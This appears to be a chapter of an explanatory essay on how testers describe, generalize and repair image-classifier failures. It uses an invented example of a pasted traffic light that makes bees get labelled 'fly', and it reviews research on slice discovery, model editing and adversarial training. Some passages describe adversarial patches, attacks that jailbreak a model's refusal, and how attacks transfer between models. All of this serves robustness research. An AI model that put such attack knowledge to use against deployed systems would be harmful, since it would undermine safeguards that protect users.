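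In *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018) found that participants were more willing to accept a causal claim about a stable relationship than about an unstable one of the same average strength.

One claim is clearly more stable than another if it holds wherever the other does, and in further circumstances too. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which circumstances matter. Counting them doesn't help, because any true generalization about a system survives countless irrelevant changes, such as a change in "the price of tea in China", to use Hitchcock and Woodward's example. A developer should care about the animals, cameras and model versions that the product will have to handle.

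### Breadth and guidance

Blanchard and colleagues argue that the word "stability" covers two different virtues. They illustrate one of them, breadth, with a gene that leads people to take risks. Mary has the gene and went bungee-jumping. One could explain this by saying that the gene causes bungee-jumping or that it causes risk-taking. The first claim holds only where carriers of the gene can afford to jump and live near somewhere that offers it. The second is broader because it holds in all those circumstances and in others, such as where carriers drive recklessly instead. Blanchard and colleagues would consider the narrower explanation defective even if all carriers happened to live where bungee-jumping was the easiest risk to take, so that the two relationships were equally strong.

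Their example of guidance is cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease only if it is low-density. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" are true of the same patients, so neither is broader. The second claim is better because it states a condition the first leaves out. Someone who relies on it will not worry about a patient whose cholesterol is all high-density.

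Almost every causal generalization has exceptions. Breadth deals with them by adding cases that a claim wrongly leaves out, and guidance by excluding those it wrongly includes.

For the classifier, "on bees and wasps, a pasted traffic light produces 'fly'" adds guidance, because the developer learns not to expect the failure on dogs, though it covers no new failures. "A patch with coloured circles produces 'fly'" adds breadth, because the traffic light works through its coloured circles and a bunch of balloons could supply those too. Blanchard and colleagues give a medical example with the same structure. Pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung) by causing thrombosis (the formation of a blood clot). Smoking and birth control pills can also cause thrombosis, so "thrombosis causes embolisms" is broader than "pregnancy causes embolisms".

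A tester can also make a claim cover more cases by describing the effect more broadly, as in the gene example. Suppose the traffic light makes the classifier label 40% of the beetles "ladybird". A tester who counts only "fly" labels will record almost no effect on beetles, but the claim "coloured circles make the classifier name the wrong insect" covers bees, wasps and beetles. It therefore helps to record which label the model gave, not only whether it gave the expected wrong one.

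A developer needs a claim that is broad and states its limits. If they know only that traffic lights cause errors on bees and wasps, they may search the data for traffic lights and overlook a bee beside some balloons. A claim that coloured circles cause errors, with no mention of bees and wasps, may lead them to waste time on pictures of dogs. The claim that coloured circles make the model label bees and wasps as "fly" avoids both mistakes, if further tests support it.

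A claim sometimes has to be narrowed to give useful guidance. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually cures patients with one variant of a gene. Patients with another variant sometimes recover and sometimes get worse, for reasons too intricate to describe. Restricting the claim to the first group makes it safe to act on, but leaves out the patients in the second group whom the treatment would have helped. When the claim is about a model's failures, narrowing it can leave errors unnoticed. If the model mistakes bees and wasps for flies, and also a few beetles, but nobody can say which beetles, then developers who rely on a claim restricted to bees and wasps won't look for the beetle errors. Where errors have serious consequences, developers should prefer the broader claim and accept some false alarms.

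But breadth is useful only up to a point. "Some patches cause some errors" holds for nearly every classifier but gives almost no information. Franklin-Hall fears that interventionism will recommend statements like this.

### Depth and what-if questions

Hitchcock and Woodward instead consider an explanation deeper if its generalization lets us correctly answer more what-if questions. In their view, perhaps the most fundamental way to achieve this is to turn a background condition into a variable. For example, Galileo's law holds only for falls on Earth, but Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they also cover falls on Mars.

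The table of animals does the same for the traffic light. Let X be the patch (grey or traffic light), Z the animal, and Y the rate of "fly". The original finding about bees gives Y for two cases, one for each patch. The generalization Y = G(X, Z) gives Y for eight, because the animal is now a variable instead of always being a bee.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that this standard favors explanations that give guidance but does not take breadth into account. If Jane had an embolism, we can explain it by her pregnancy and learn what would have happened if she had not been pregnant, or explain it by her thrombosis and learn what would have happened without the thrombosis. The two explanations answer different questions, but neither answers more questions than the other, so the standard gives no reason to prefer the broader one.

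Hitchcock and Woodward would probably not regard this as a defect. They argue that an explanation needs to generalize to how the same object would behave if its properties were different, rather than to other objects. This works well for much of what a tester does, because showing a classifier a dog instead of a bee changes the input to the same classifier. But a retrained classifier is a different object. Developers replace their models regularly, so they have a practical reason to want claims that also hold for the next model, even if this doesn't help explain the original failure.

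### How to test stability

Before collecting new pictures, the tester should write down the claim and list which pictures it predicts will fail and which will not. Otherwise the tester can too easily adjust the claim to fit the results. The restriction "on bees and wasps" came from looking at the table, so the same table can't confirm it. A tester who compares forty kinds of animal at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two of them to stand out by chance.

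The following tests each change a different part of the background:

1. **Fresh images.** The tester repeats the experiment on photographs of bees and wasps that played no part in finding the patch. If the effect shrinks, the original photographs were unusual in some way.
2. **New positions and backgrounds.** The tester moves the patch around and uses bees on flowers, on a hive and on a window. Each new position needs its own grey patch for comparison, because covering a wing may matter more than covering a leaf.
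3. **Natural triggers.** The tester photographs bees near real traffic lights or other coloured circles. A pasted light has sharp edges and sits in front of everything else, whereas a real one may be distant and out of focus.
4. **Retrained copies.** The tester trains the same design again from a different random starting point and runs the same pictures through it.
5. **Cases predicted not to fail.** The tester pastes traffic lights into pictures of dogs and beetles, and grey circles into pictures of bees.

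Earlier results show why natural triggers and retrained copies should be tested separately. In the trial that paired clothing with traffic classes, synthetic patches usually worked, but natural ones almost never did. Nakkiran's specially designed attack rarely transferred to a newly trained network. Hitchcock and Woodward describe a similar problem with a rule that relates a plant's height to the total water it receives. The rule may work for ordinary watering, but it fails if a gardener pours all the water on the plant on the last day of the growing season. Similarly, whether a claim about traffic lights holds may depend on how the traffic light got into the picture.

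The only direct way to test guidance about where a flaw occurs is to try cases that are predicted not to fail. If the flaw is correctly described as occurring "on bees and wasps", it should be absent from other pictures. How much a result with no failures can establish depends on the number of pictures tested. If none of 100 dog photographs fails, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

The best test cases distinguish between different readings of the condition. A flaw reported for "bees and wasps" might really affect striped insects, or insects with clear wings. Testing striped beetles and dragonflies would help separate the two readings, and the developer would then know what to expect from insects that nobody has tested.

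Knowing how a cause works can suggest which cases to test. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of nerve cells, which signal by releasing chemicals that bind to receptors on the next cell. Anyone who knows this can predict that the signal will fail if a drug already occupies the receptors. Similarly, if a tester found that coloured circles worked by activating the part of the network that responds to a fly's eyes, an obvious next test would be to try close-up photographs of insects with large red eyes.

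### How often people describe a group of failures correctly

Developers often start with many errors and no fix. A slice discovery algorithm sorts these errors into slices, which are groups of similar pictures on which the model does badly. A person then looks at a slice and describes it, for example as "stop signs in snow". Developers might respond by collecting more photographs in snowy regions or delaying the product's release there, but both would be a waste if the description was wrong.

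*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often such descriptions are right. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs, then showed groups of 20 photographs to 15 computer science students. Some groups came from one of two algorithms, DOMINO or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. Each student wrote descriptions for 12 groups. The researchers looked for new photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

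There were enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of those 136 were correct. The figure was 73% for groups from DOMINO, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between DOMINO and random errors was statistically significant.

Descriptions that fitted nearly every picture in a group were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. Among groups from the two algorithms, descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for pictures with many errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of all trains and also 30% of trains in snow, or 60 out of 200 snowy trains. An algorithm could put 20 of those 60 into a group. "Trains in snow" would then fit every picture, and the model would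 have missed every train in the group, even though snow makes no difference to its error rate.

People also disagreed about how to describe the groups. Three students described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the two algorithms. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed.

The study is small, and its 20-point threshold is strict, since a description counts as wrong if the group it describes has a gap of 15 points. But the three methods ranked in the same order when the threshold changed. The test is lenient in that it checks only whether the model makes more errors on the group. Pictures taken in snow may also be darker or show fewer people, so a correct description does not establish the cause of the errors.

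Several participants wanted to see more than the 20 pictures in the group, and one wanted to retrieve other images from the dataset to check the description. Johnson and colleagues recommend building this check into the tools by retrieving pictures that might contradict the description, since most existing tools retrieve pictures that resemble the supporting ones.

### Testing descriptions by generating new failures

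Another way to check a description is to use it to produce new failures. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) presents MultiMon, a system that does this for text-to-image models. Many of these models first use CLIP to turn the text into a list of numbers. If two sentences with different meanings get nearly the same numbers, the model will probably draw the same picture for both, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

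MultiMon first searches a large collection of sentences for pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically but that another language model encodes differently, and keeps the 150 most similar pairs. It then prompts a language model, such as GPT-4, to describe the general mistakes the pairs have in common. Finally, it uses a language model to write new pairs from each description, and checks whether CLIP confuses those as well.

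This produced 14 descriptions of failures, such as ignoring negation or confusing "a few" with "many". For 12 of them, CLIP confused at least half of the new pairs, and for seven it confused at least three quarters. GPT-4's training data may have mentioned some of these weaknesses, so the researchers also asked language models to list CLIP's failures without showing them any pairs. The models named only two of the 14, and CLIP confused an average of 29.3% of the pairs generated from their descriptions, which suggests that the method's success depended mostly on the collected failures.

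The researchers then ran 100 of MultiMon's pairs through four image generators, along with 100 comparison pairs from a version of the system that started from random sentences. Two of the researchers judged the pictures without knowing which system had produced the text. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and for about 20% of the comparison pairs. The comparison matters because image generators in 2023 made many mistakes on ordinary requests.

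Tong and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions held for new topics and other models. CLIP confused 74.6% of the pairs they requested about self-driving cars and 66.9% of those about Pokémon Go, a game released after both sentence collections they had used. Two image generators that did not rely on CLIP in the same way, DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3, failed on about 70% of the inputs. That last result comes from only 27 inputs, which the researchers had originally chosen as illustrations, so it probably overstates how well the failures carry over.

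Some failures were specific to one encoder. When the researchers ran MultiMon on T5, the encoder in DeepFloyd, it found a problem with ambiguous pronouns that CLIP did not have. Whether a failure does harm can also depend on the type of output. A still picture of a wind turbine looks much the same whether the turbine is turning or at rest, so confusing the two descriptions does no harm in an image. But a video generator showed a spinning turbine when asked for one at rest.

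MultiMon's descriptions held up better than the students', but the percentages are not comparable because the models, tasks and definitions of success all differed. A more useful difference is that MultiMon tested each description on new cases before anyone relied on it. SAIA, the 2025 agent described earlier, also revises claims that fail. In DASH, also from 2025, the pictures misled some models far more often than others, which shows that even real and repeatable failures vary between models.

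### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that findings about the inside of language models, too, often fail to generalize because the evidence bears on a different question from the one in the claim. They sort questions using computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme, which separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in one particular case.

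Their running example is refusal, where a model declines to help with a harmful request. The activations in the table are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply when it should refuse.

| Question | What a positive finding supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go together with refusal? | One can predict refusal from them | The model uses them to decide whether to refuse |
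| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | They affect refusal under the conditions tested | They are the only mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| For one jailbreak that worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have worked on that prompt | It would work on other prompts |

Answering the last question requires the strongest evidence, but the answer applies to only one prompt. Better causal evidence does not by itself make a claim more stable. For example, a tester can run a model on one photograph of a bee with and without the traffic light and establish beyond doubt what caused the error, but still know nothing about how the model handles photographs of wasps.

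Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method supported. A common pattern was extending a finding from one set of inputs to inputs in general. The figure is rough because language models did most of the classification. When seven models repeated the task with fixed instructions, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%. The figure also covers only wording, so a paper with an overstated claim may still contain a sound experiment.

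They cite results from other groups to support the broader worry. Heap and co-workers reported in 2025 that automatic methods for describing a network's internal features can get high scores even on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In the same year, Kantamneni and co-workers found that detectors built on such features failed when the type of input changed.

To prevent such overstatement, Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist on which researchers state, among other things, what they varied to test robustness and where the claim stops applying. For the traffic light, an accurate entry would list the four animals, one version of the classifier and pasted patches of one size. It would leave out real scenes and retrained models until somebody had tested them.

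They also recommend borrowing the idea of transportability from causal inference, which concerns when a causal finding from one setting remains valid in another. In the simplest case, the settings differ only in how common each group is. The tester can then calculate the effect in the new setting by weighting the effect in each group by that group's share:

effect in new setting = Σ (share of group) × (effect in group)

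A camera at a beehive might see 90% bees and 10% wasps. Based on the table, traffic lights would raise its rate of "fly" by 0.9 × 57 + 0.1 × 41, or about 55 points. For a garden camera that sees 10% bees, 5% wasps and 85% beetles, the increase would be about 9 points. The overall average of 25 points would be badly wrong for both.

This calculation works only if the effect within each group stays the same. Suppose the beehive camera switches to infrared at night and records everything in grey. The mixture of bees and wasps is the same, so the formula still gives 55 points. But in the colour and shape experiment, the traffic light had little effect once it was grey. The tester would have to measure the effect again at night, or add "in colour photographs" to the claim.

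## Actionability: what a developer can change

Suppose further tests confirm that coloured circles make the classifier label bees and wasps as "fly". The developer can now explain the failure but can't keep the circles out of the photos, because people will go on photographing bees near traffic lights and balloons. Similarly, Ross notes in *Causal Explanation in Biology* that the moon's position affects the tides, although nobody can move the moon. To change an outcome like this, someone has to find another cause they can control, which for the developer is how the model responds to the circles.

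### The second causal claim

Let X be the patch pasted into a photograph of a bee, and let Y be the rate at which the model answers "fly". For the original model, Y = G(X). In the invented data, G(traffic light) is 60% and G(grey) is 3%, so replacing the grey patch with the traffic light raises the rate by 57 percentage points. Pasting in another patch changes X but not G. A repair replaces G with a different rule, G′, so that Y = G′(X). *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses the term "interventional" for any operation on a causal model, including replacing the rule for a variable and fixing the variable at one value.

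A point of control is something a developer can change directly, such as the training data or the weights. Call it C. The developer needs to know that changing C from its present value c to a new value c′ would have two results:

|G′(traffic light) − G′(grey)| < |G(traffic light) − G(grey)|

H′(Z) ≈ H(Z)

H is the rest of what the model should do, such as how its label depends on which insect, Z, is in an ordinary picture. The first line means that the change weakens the unwanted dependence, and the second line means that it leaves the dependences in H intact.

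Evidence that the circles cause the error does not establish either line. For example, Casper and colleagues suspect that the cat-and-carton errors come from the training pictures, which is a claim about C. Testing it would require removing the pictures of cats in cartons, retraining the model and pasting the cat in again.

The second line rules out crude repairs. If the developer deletes "fly" from the list of labels, the patch no longer affects how often the model predicts "fly", but the model misclassifies every real fly.

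| Model (invented data) | Bees with grey patch labelled "fly" | Bees with traffic light labelled "fly" | Real flies labelled "fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 60% | 92% |
| Retrained with extra ordinary photographs | 3% | 45% | 92% |
| Retrained with as many photographs containing coloured circles | 3% | 8% | 90% |
| "Fly" deleted from the labels | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model retrained on ordinary photographs is a control, because retraining also changes the order of the pictures and the total amount of training. Retraining on photographs with circles reduces the effect of the traffic light from 57 points to 5. Retraining on ordinary photographs reduces it to 42, so the circles account for 37 points of the 52-point reduction. They also reduce performance on real flies by 2 points. These results don't show whether the repair also fixes failures that the developer did not use to build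 it.

### Points of control

| Point of control | What the developer must know about the flaw | Typical side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which property misleads the model, and which labels it wrongly goes with | New accidental patterns |
| Training objective | How to produce or measure the property during training | Lower accuracy where the property is useful |
| Weights | Which weights to change, and what the model should output instead | Errors on related inputs |
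| Internal activations | Which activations produce the failure, and how far to shift them | Changes to unrelated outputs, extra computation on every run |
| Input checks | How to detect the property in an input | False alarms |
| Permitted uses | Where the failure occurs and how much harm it does | Loss of uses that worked well |

New training data can replace one accidental pattern with another. If the developer adds 500 photographs that all show bees beside coloured circles, circles become a sign of "bee", and the next model may label a fly near a traffic light as a bee. Adding circles to pictures of every insect avoids this, because circles then no longer indicate which insect is pictured.

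When nobody knows which training examples are responsible for a flaw, influence functions can help by estimating how much each example improves or harms the model's performance. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) cites a robotics project that used them to find and discard harmful demonstrations. The project achieved the best results of its time with 33% of the original training data.

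To change the training objective, the developer could add a penalty to the loss:

L + λ·(f(x⁺) − f(x))²

Here f(x) is the model's confidence in "fly" for a photograph x, x⁺ is the same photograph with circles pasted in, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Computing the penalty requires a program that can add the property to any picture, which is easy for circles and harder for bad weather. Training with the penalty might also make the model ignore circles that matter, such as the spots on a ladybird.

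The developer can also change the finished model, either by editing some of its weights once or by shifting its activations every time it runs. Both can be quicker than retraining, but they require knowledge of the model's internals that tests on pictures don't provide. The side effects depend partly on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested three methods of unlearning, which means making a model lose specific knowledge. With the data and methods fixed, all three did less damage to other knowledge in models whose internal representations were less entangled.

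An input check changes which pictures reach the model but leaves its G as it is. Suppose 20 of 10,000 photographs contain coloured circles, and a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 18 photographs correctly and about 200 wrongly, and somebody has to deal with all of them.

Restricting a model's permitted uses requires the least knowledge of what causes the flaw. For example, a developer can let the model answer only when it is confident and send other cases elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues cite such a system that matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98% lower cost. But this approach would not catch confident errors, such as the one on the bee with the traffic light in Casper and colleagues' study.

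### Choosing a point of control

Ross proposes three criteria for deciding which causes belong in a biological explanation, and they are also useful for choosing a repair. The first is minimal control, which is Woodward's basic standard for a cause. The second is ideal control, which is fast, strong and stable. A lack of vitamin C has this kind of control over scurvy, because it makes the disease very likely within a relevant time, whatever a person's climate or exercise habits. An unhealthy diet has weaker control over heart disease, since many people with bad diets never develop it.

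Few repairs to a model are fast, effective and lasting. A developer can install an input check quickly, but it only stops the inputs its detector catches. Editing weights can be fast and effective, but the edit is lost when the developer trains the next model from scratch. New training data takes longer to work, but the repair is more likely to last because the developer can reuse the data for the next model. It can therefore make sense to install a check immediately and remove it once a retrained model passes the tests. Ross's criteria do not cover side effects, so the developer still has to check for them separately.

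Ross's last criterion is more control, which comes from knowing the steps between a cause and its effect, because each step is another place to intervene. A measles vaccine, for example, acts on immune cells, which then stop the virus from invading the body when a person is exposed to it. The developer can't limit the model's exposure to coloured circles, so they would like to find a step inside the model where they can intervene instead.

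Interpretability researchers look for such steps by studying how models work internally. Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if its insights guide actions toward goals outside the field, such as better performance or safety. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without the insight.

Actionability can be assessed along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. "The classifier relies on spurious features" scores low on both. "Add coloured circles to 500 pictures of each insect and retrain" is concrete but has no validation until somebody does it and measures the result.

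Orgad and colleagues also object that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another. They want comparisons with simple alternatives such as prompting (giving the model better instructions) and fine-tuning (training it further on selected examples). On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models, these alternatives often did better than interpretability methods. The model retrained on ordinary photographs is such a baseline. If that retraining had removed 50 of the 57 points, the developer would have gained little from discovering the circles.

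Some researchers defend interpretability as basic science because nobody can predict which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this argument and do not require every study to be actionable. Their standard of actionability is easier to defend for reports of product flaws, because somebody has to repair those flaws.

### Does finding a behaviour show where to repair it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used facts stored in language models to test the intuitive assumption that a developer who wants to change a behaviour should find and change the part of the model that produces it. These models pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each word.

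The main experiment used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, could state correctly. To locate each fact, the researchers used a method called causal tracing:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", with a probability of 0.923.
2. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
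3. They run the noisy prompt again, but at one word they restore the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers to their values from the first run.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

(p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.46, their tracing effect would be about 0.5.

The researchers then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They edited different layers and measured how far the false answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

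Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits the model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within each layer for tracing to predict. But that can't be the whole explanation, because tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit used the same noisy input as the tracing,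 a task of little practical use.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information as it runs, which is a different question from where a developer's change would work best. Each layer adds to what earlier layers have computed, so an edit in one layer may override information from several others. In the notation above, tracing changes activations and keeps the model's rules fixed, so it gives information about G. Editing changes the rules, and its success depends on G′.

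A successful edit is also weak evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model more truthful by changing individual attention heads, which are components of an attention layer. Of 24 heads picked at random, five gave results as good as an edit of 16 heads. A simple classifier could not reliably tell what was true from the information in any of those five heads.

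*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) confirms the doubts about causal tracing but argues that better localization helps. It distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from the later components that turn it into an answer. Methods that trace only the output tend to find the later components, so an edit there may block one way of expressing the fact without removing the fact itself.

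In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned three language models to give the wrong sport for selected athletes, changing the same number of weights in different places. They trained the edits on sentence completions and tested them with multiple-choice questions. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully, producing the new answer more often than the other edits by over 40 percentage points. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information, while those edited in the lookup layers recovered only about 20%.

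The relearning result comes from one task, because in the others the models relearned too easily or too little for a useful comparison. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, most locations did about equally well. Still, the study gives developers a good reason to test a repair with new question formats and some retraining, because an edit can pass the test it was built for without removing the flaw. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that unlearning barely changed the activations in the first two-thirds of a model's layers, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still there.

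Some behaviours also have no single location. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines how a model updates a stored value in tasks based on two algebraic systems. In one system, disabling a single connection removed 94% of the effect of editing that value. In the other, disabling any single component removed at most 24%.

Researchers have had trouble settling these questions because they don't know where a trained model stores a piece of knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localization method against another is circular, since both could be wrong. Its testbed fixes the storage location before the model sees the data, so researchers can compare the location a method identifies with the actual one.

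*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compares a localized repair with ordinary fine-tuning on the same corrections. In a Qwen model, the localized repair trained 3.3 million weights instead of 15 million. It corrected the agent's failures almost as well, scoring 0.225 against 0.205 (lower is better), and did less damage to behaviour that was already good. Results varied across five model families, so a developer should treat a location as a candidate for C and test the edit there against fine-tuning the whole model.

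### How internal interventions can mislead

Researchers often test a component's importance by removing its contribution and seeing what changes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this to a language model with 7 billion weights, replacing one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less.

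In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a layer that contributes 2.0 points to an answer's score would then lower the score by only about 0.6. A tester could wrongly conclude that the layer hardly matters, and a developer who removed it to repair a flaw could find that most of the flaw remained.

Removal tests can also miss a cause when another cause is enough by itself. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. If you take away either one, the bottle still breaks. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that the same could happen in neural networks. Suppose either of two components can raise a model's confidence in "fly" to 0.90, and both together raise it to 0.92. Removing one lowers the confidence by only 0.02, so a tester who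 removes them one at a time will find no important cause.

When either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, removing both would reveal them, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs, and there may be groups of three or more. Mueller also recommends activating inactive components to see whether any of them can produce the behaviour alone. It isn't clear how common the problem is. When Mueller wrote, researchers had found backup components in large language models, but no case in which several active components were each enough to produce the behaviour. Usually each component adds something measurable. SAIA, the agent that tests claims about visible features, had similar trouble when either of two features was enough.

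An intervention also risks putting the model into a state that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that three common methods produce such states. They also built a small network to show how such states can mislead. It has three internal units and outputs class A if their total is above zero. Natural examples of A activate either the first unit or the second, and natural examples of B activate none. No natural example activates the third unit.

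To turn B into A, the researchers add the average difference between the two classes to the activations that feed these units. For one example of B, the first two units stay at zero, the third rises to 0.5, and the output becomes A. The output changed because of the third unit, which natural inputs never activate, so the intervention only appears to confirm that the network tells A from B along this direction. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention can also make the network output a third class, C, in a context where it otherwise would not.

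Divergence is often harmless, for example when the changed part doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues reduced it by penalizing activations far from natural ones, though they note that this does not rule out hidden pathways. They recommend reporting how far the activations diverge and testing the intervention in different contexts. These checks are especially important when the intervention is itself the repair, because the product will then run in these unusual states every day.

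### What a flaw report needs

The person who finds a flaw often can't repair it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind flaw reporting in software security. It proposes standardized reports that make flaws easier to submit, reproduce and prioritize. It also calls for disclosure programs that protect researchers from legal action, and for a shared system to distribute reports, because a flaw in one company's model may affect other companies' models.

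Reproducing a failure is enough to confirm it, but choosing a repair takes causal evidence as well. For the traffic light, a useful report would include:

- the exact version of the classifier and any processing of the pictures before they reach it;
- the test photographs with both the traffic light and the grey patch, so that the recipient can reproduce the 60% and the 3%;
- the output the model should have given, since "bee" and "not sure" call for different repairs;
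- the tests that separated coloured circles from traffic lights, including explanations that failed;
- the limits of the tests, as on Joshi and colleagues' checklist, with the cases where the flaw did not appear;
- the harm the error could do, and how often the circles are likely to occur in use;
- a proposed point of control, with a note on whether anyone has tried it.

The best proposal depends on who receives the report. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't change its training data, but can check inputs or restrict uses. Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to specify who can act on a finding and how. Instructions for reproducing a failure can also help an attacker, which is a reason to send the full report, before publishing it, to people who can repair the flaw.

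### Acting without an explanation

Without knowing anything about coloured circles, a developer can add the failed pictures to the training set with their correct labels, or stop using the classifier on insects. When an error could injure someone, stopping that use immediately is usually better than waiting for an explanation.

A developer who can describe a failure precisely can withdraw the model from fewer inputs, which leaves less work for people. Suppose the classifier sorts 8,000 photographs of bees and wasps a week, 40 of which contain coloured circles, and it mislabels half of those 40. If the developer withdraws it from all bee and wasp photographs, people have to sort 8,000 photographs a week to prevent 20 errors. If the developer knows about the circles and can reliably detect them, people have to sort only the 40 photographs that contain them.

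Retraining on the failed pictures takes little effort when there are plenty of them and they resemble future cases. But the developer doesn't know which property the new model should stop using, and so can't choose pictures that vary it or check whether the model still depends on it. If every failed picture shows a bee at a roadside, the retrained model may learn to label any picture with a road "bee". It would still pass a test on similar pictures, and the developer would discover the new flaw only when the model mislabeled something else at a roadside, such as a fly.

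## Do fixes transfer in image classifiers?

The roadside bees example suggests that whether a repair seems to work depends on which pictures the developer tests it on, and researchers have tested their repairs on very different pictures.

### Five grades of fix transfer

Fix transfer means that a fix also removes failures it was not built on. To measure it, a tester needs a set of pictures T that played no part in the repair. If e(M, T) is the error rate of the original model M on those pictures, and M′ is the repaired model, the gain is

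e(M, T) − e(M′, T)

The same repair can produce a large gain on one test set and none on another. The table lists five ways a test can differ from the failures the repair was based on.

| Grade | What is new in the test | Example, for a classifier retrained on bees with pasted traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| New images, same attack | The photographs | Other bees with pasted traffic lights |
| Other attacks | How someone alters the photographs | Bees with faint static, or with a different pasted object |
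| Natural failures | Nobody alters the photographs | Bees near real traffic lights |
| Other models | The classifier | The same repair applied to a different network |
| Other places of use | The source of the photographs | Insect traps in another country, with other cameras |

The grades aren't cumulative. For instance, more varied training photographs may reduce natural failures but do nothing to stop an attacker. At every grade, the gain also has to be compared with that of a control model retrained on ordinary pictures.

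### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training, the standard repair for pixel-level attacks, looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over r in S of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, L is the loss and r is a change to the picture. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value. The attacker chooses r to maximize the loss (the maximum inside the brackets), and the developer trains the model to make the resulting loss as small as possible (the minimum outside).

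Nobody can usually compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with an attack such as projected gradient descent:

1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Attack the model as it currently is, keeping every change within S.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures.
4. Repeat with new pictures and a new attack on the adjusted model.

Running a new attack in every round matters because a model trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples could learn to handle those and remain vulnerable to others of the same kind.

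Because S appears in the formula, the developer knows that the repair is meant for new images under the same attack. The formula gives no reason to expect protection from changes outside S. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, point out that defences against one type of change typically offer no guarantee against others. They add that in earlier research, protecting a model from one type had sometimes made it more vulnerable to another.

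### Attacks that the training left out

Tramèr and Boneh proved that this conflict is unavoidable in a simple task. Each input contains one strong number, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak numbers, each only slightly correlated with the label. Suppose the strong number is right 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak numbers each average 0.02 in the label's direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then averages 200 in the label's direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

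| The classifier uses | Accuracy, no attack | Each number may change by 0.04 | All changes together may add up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong number | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The total of the weak numbers | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

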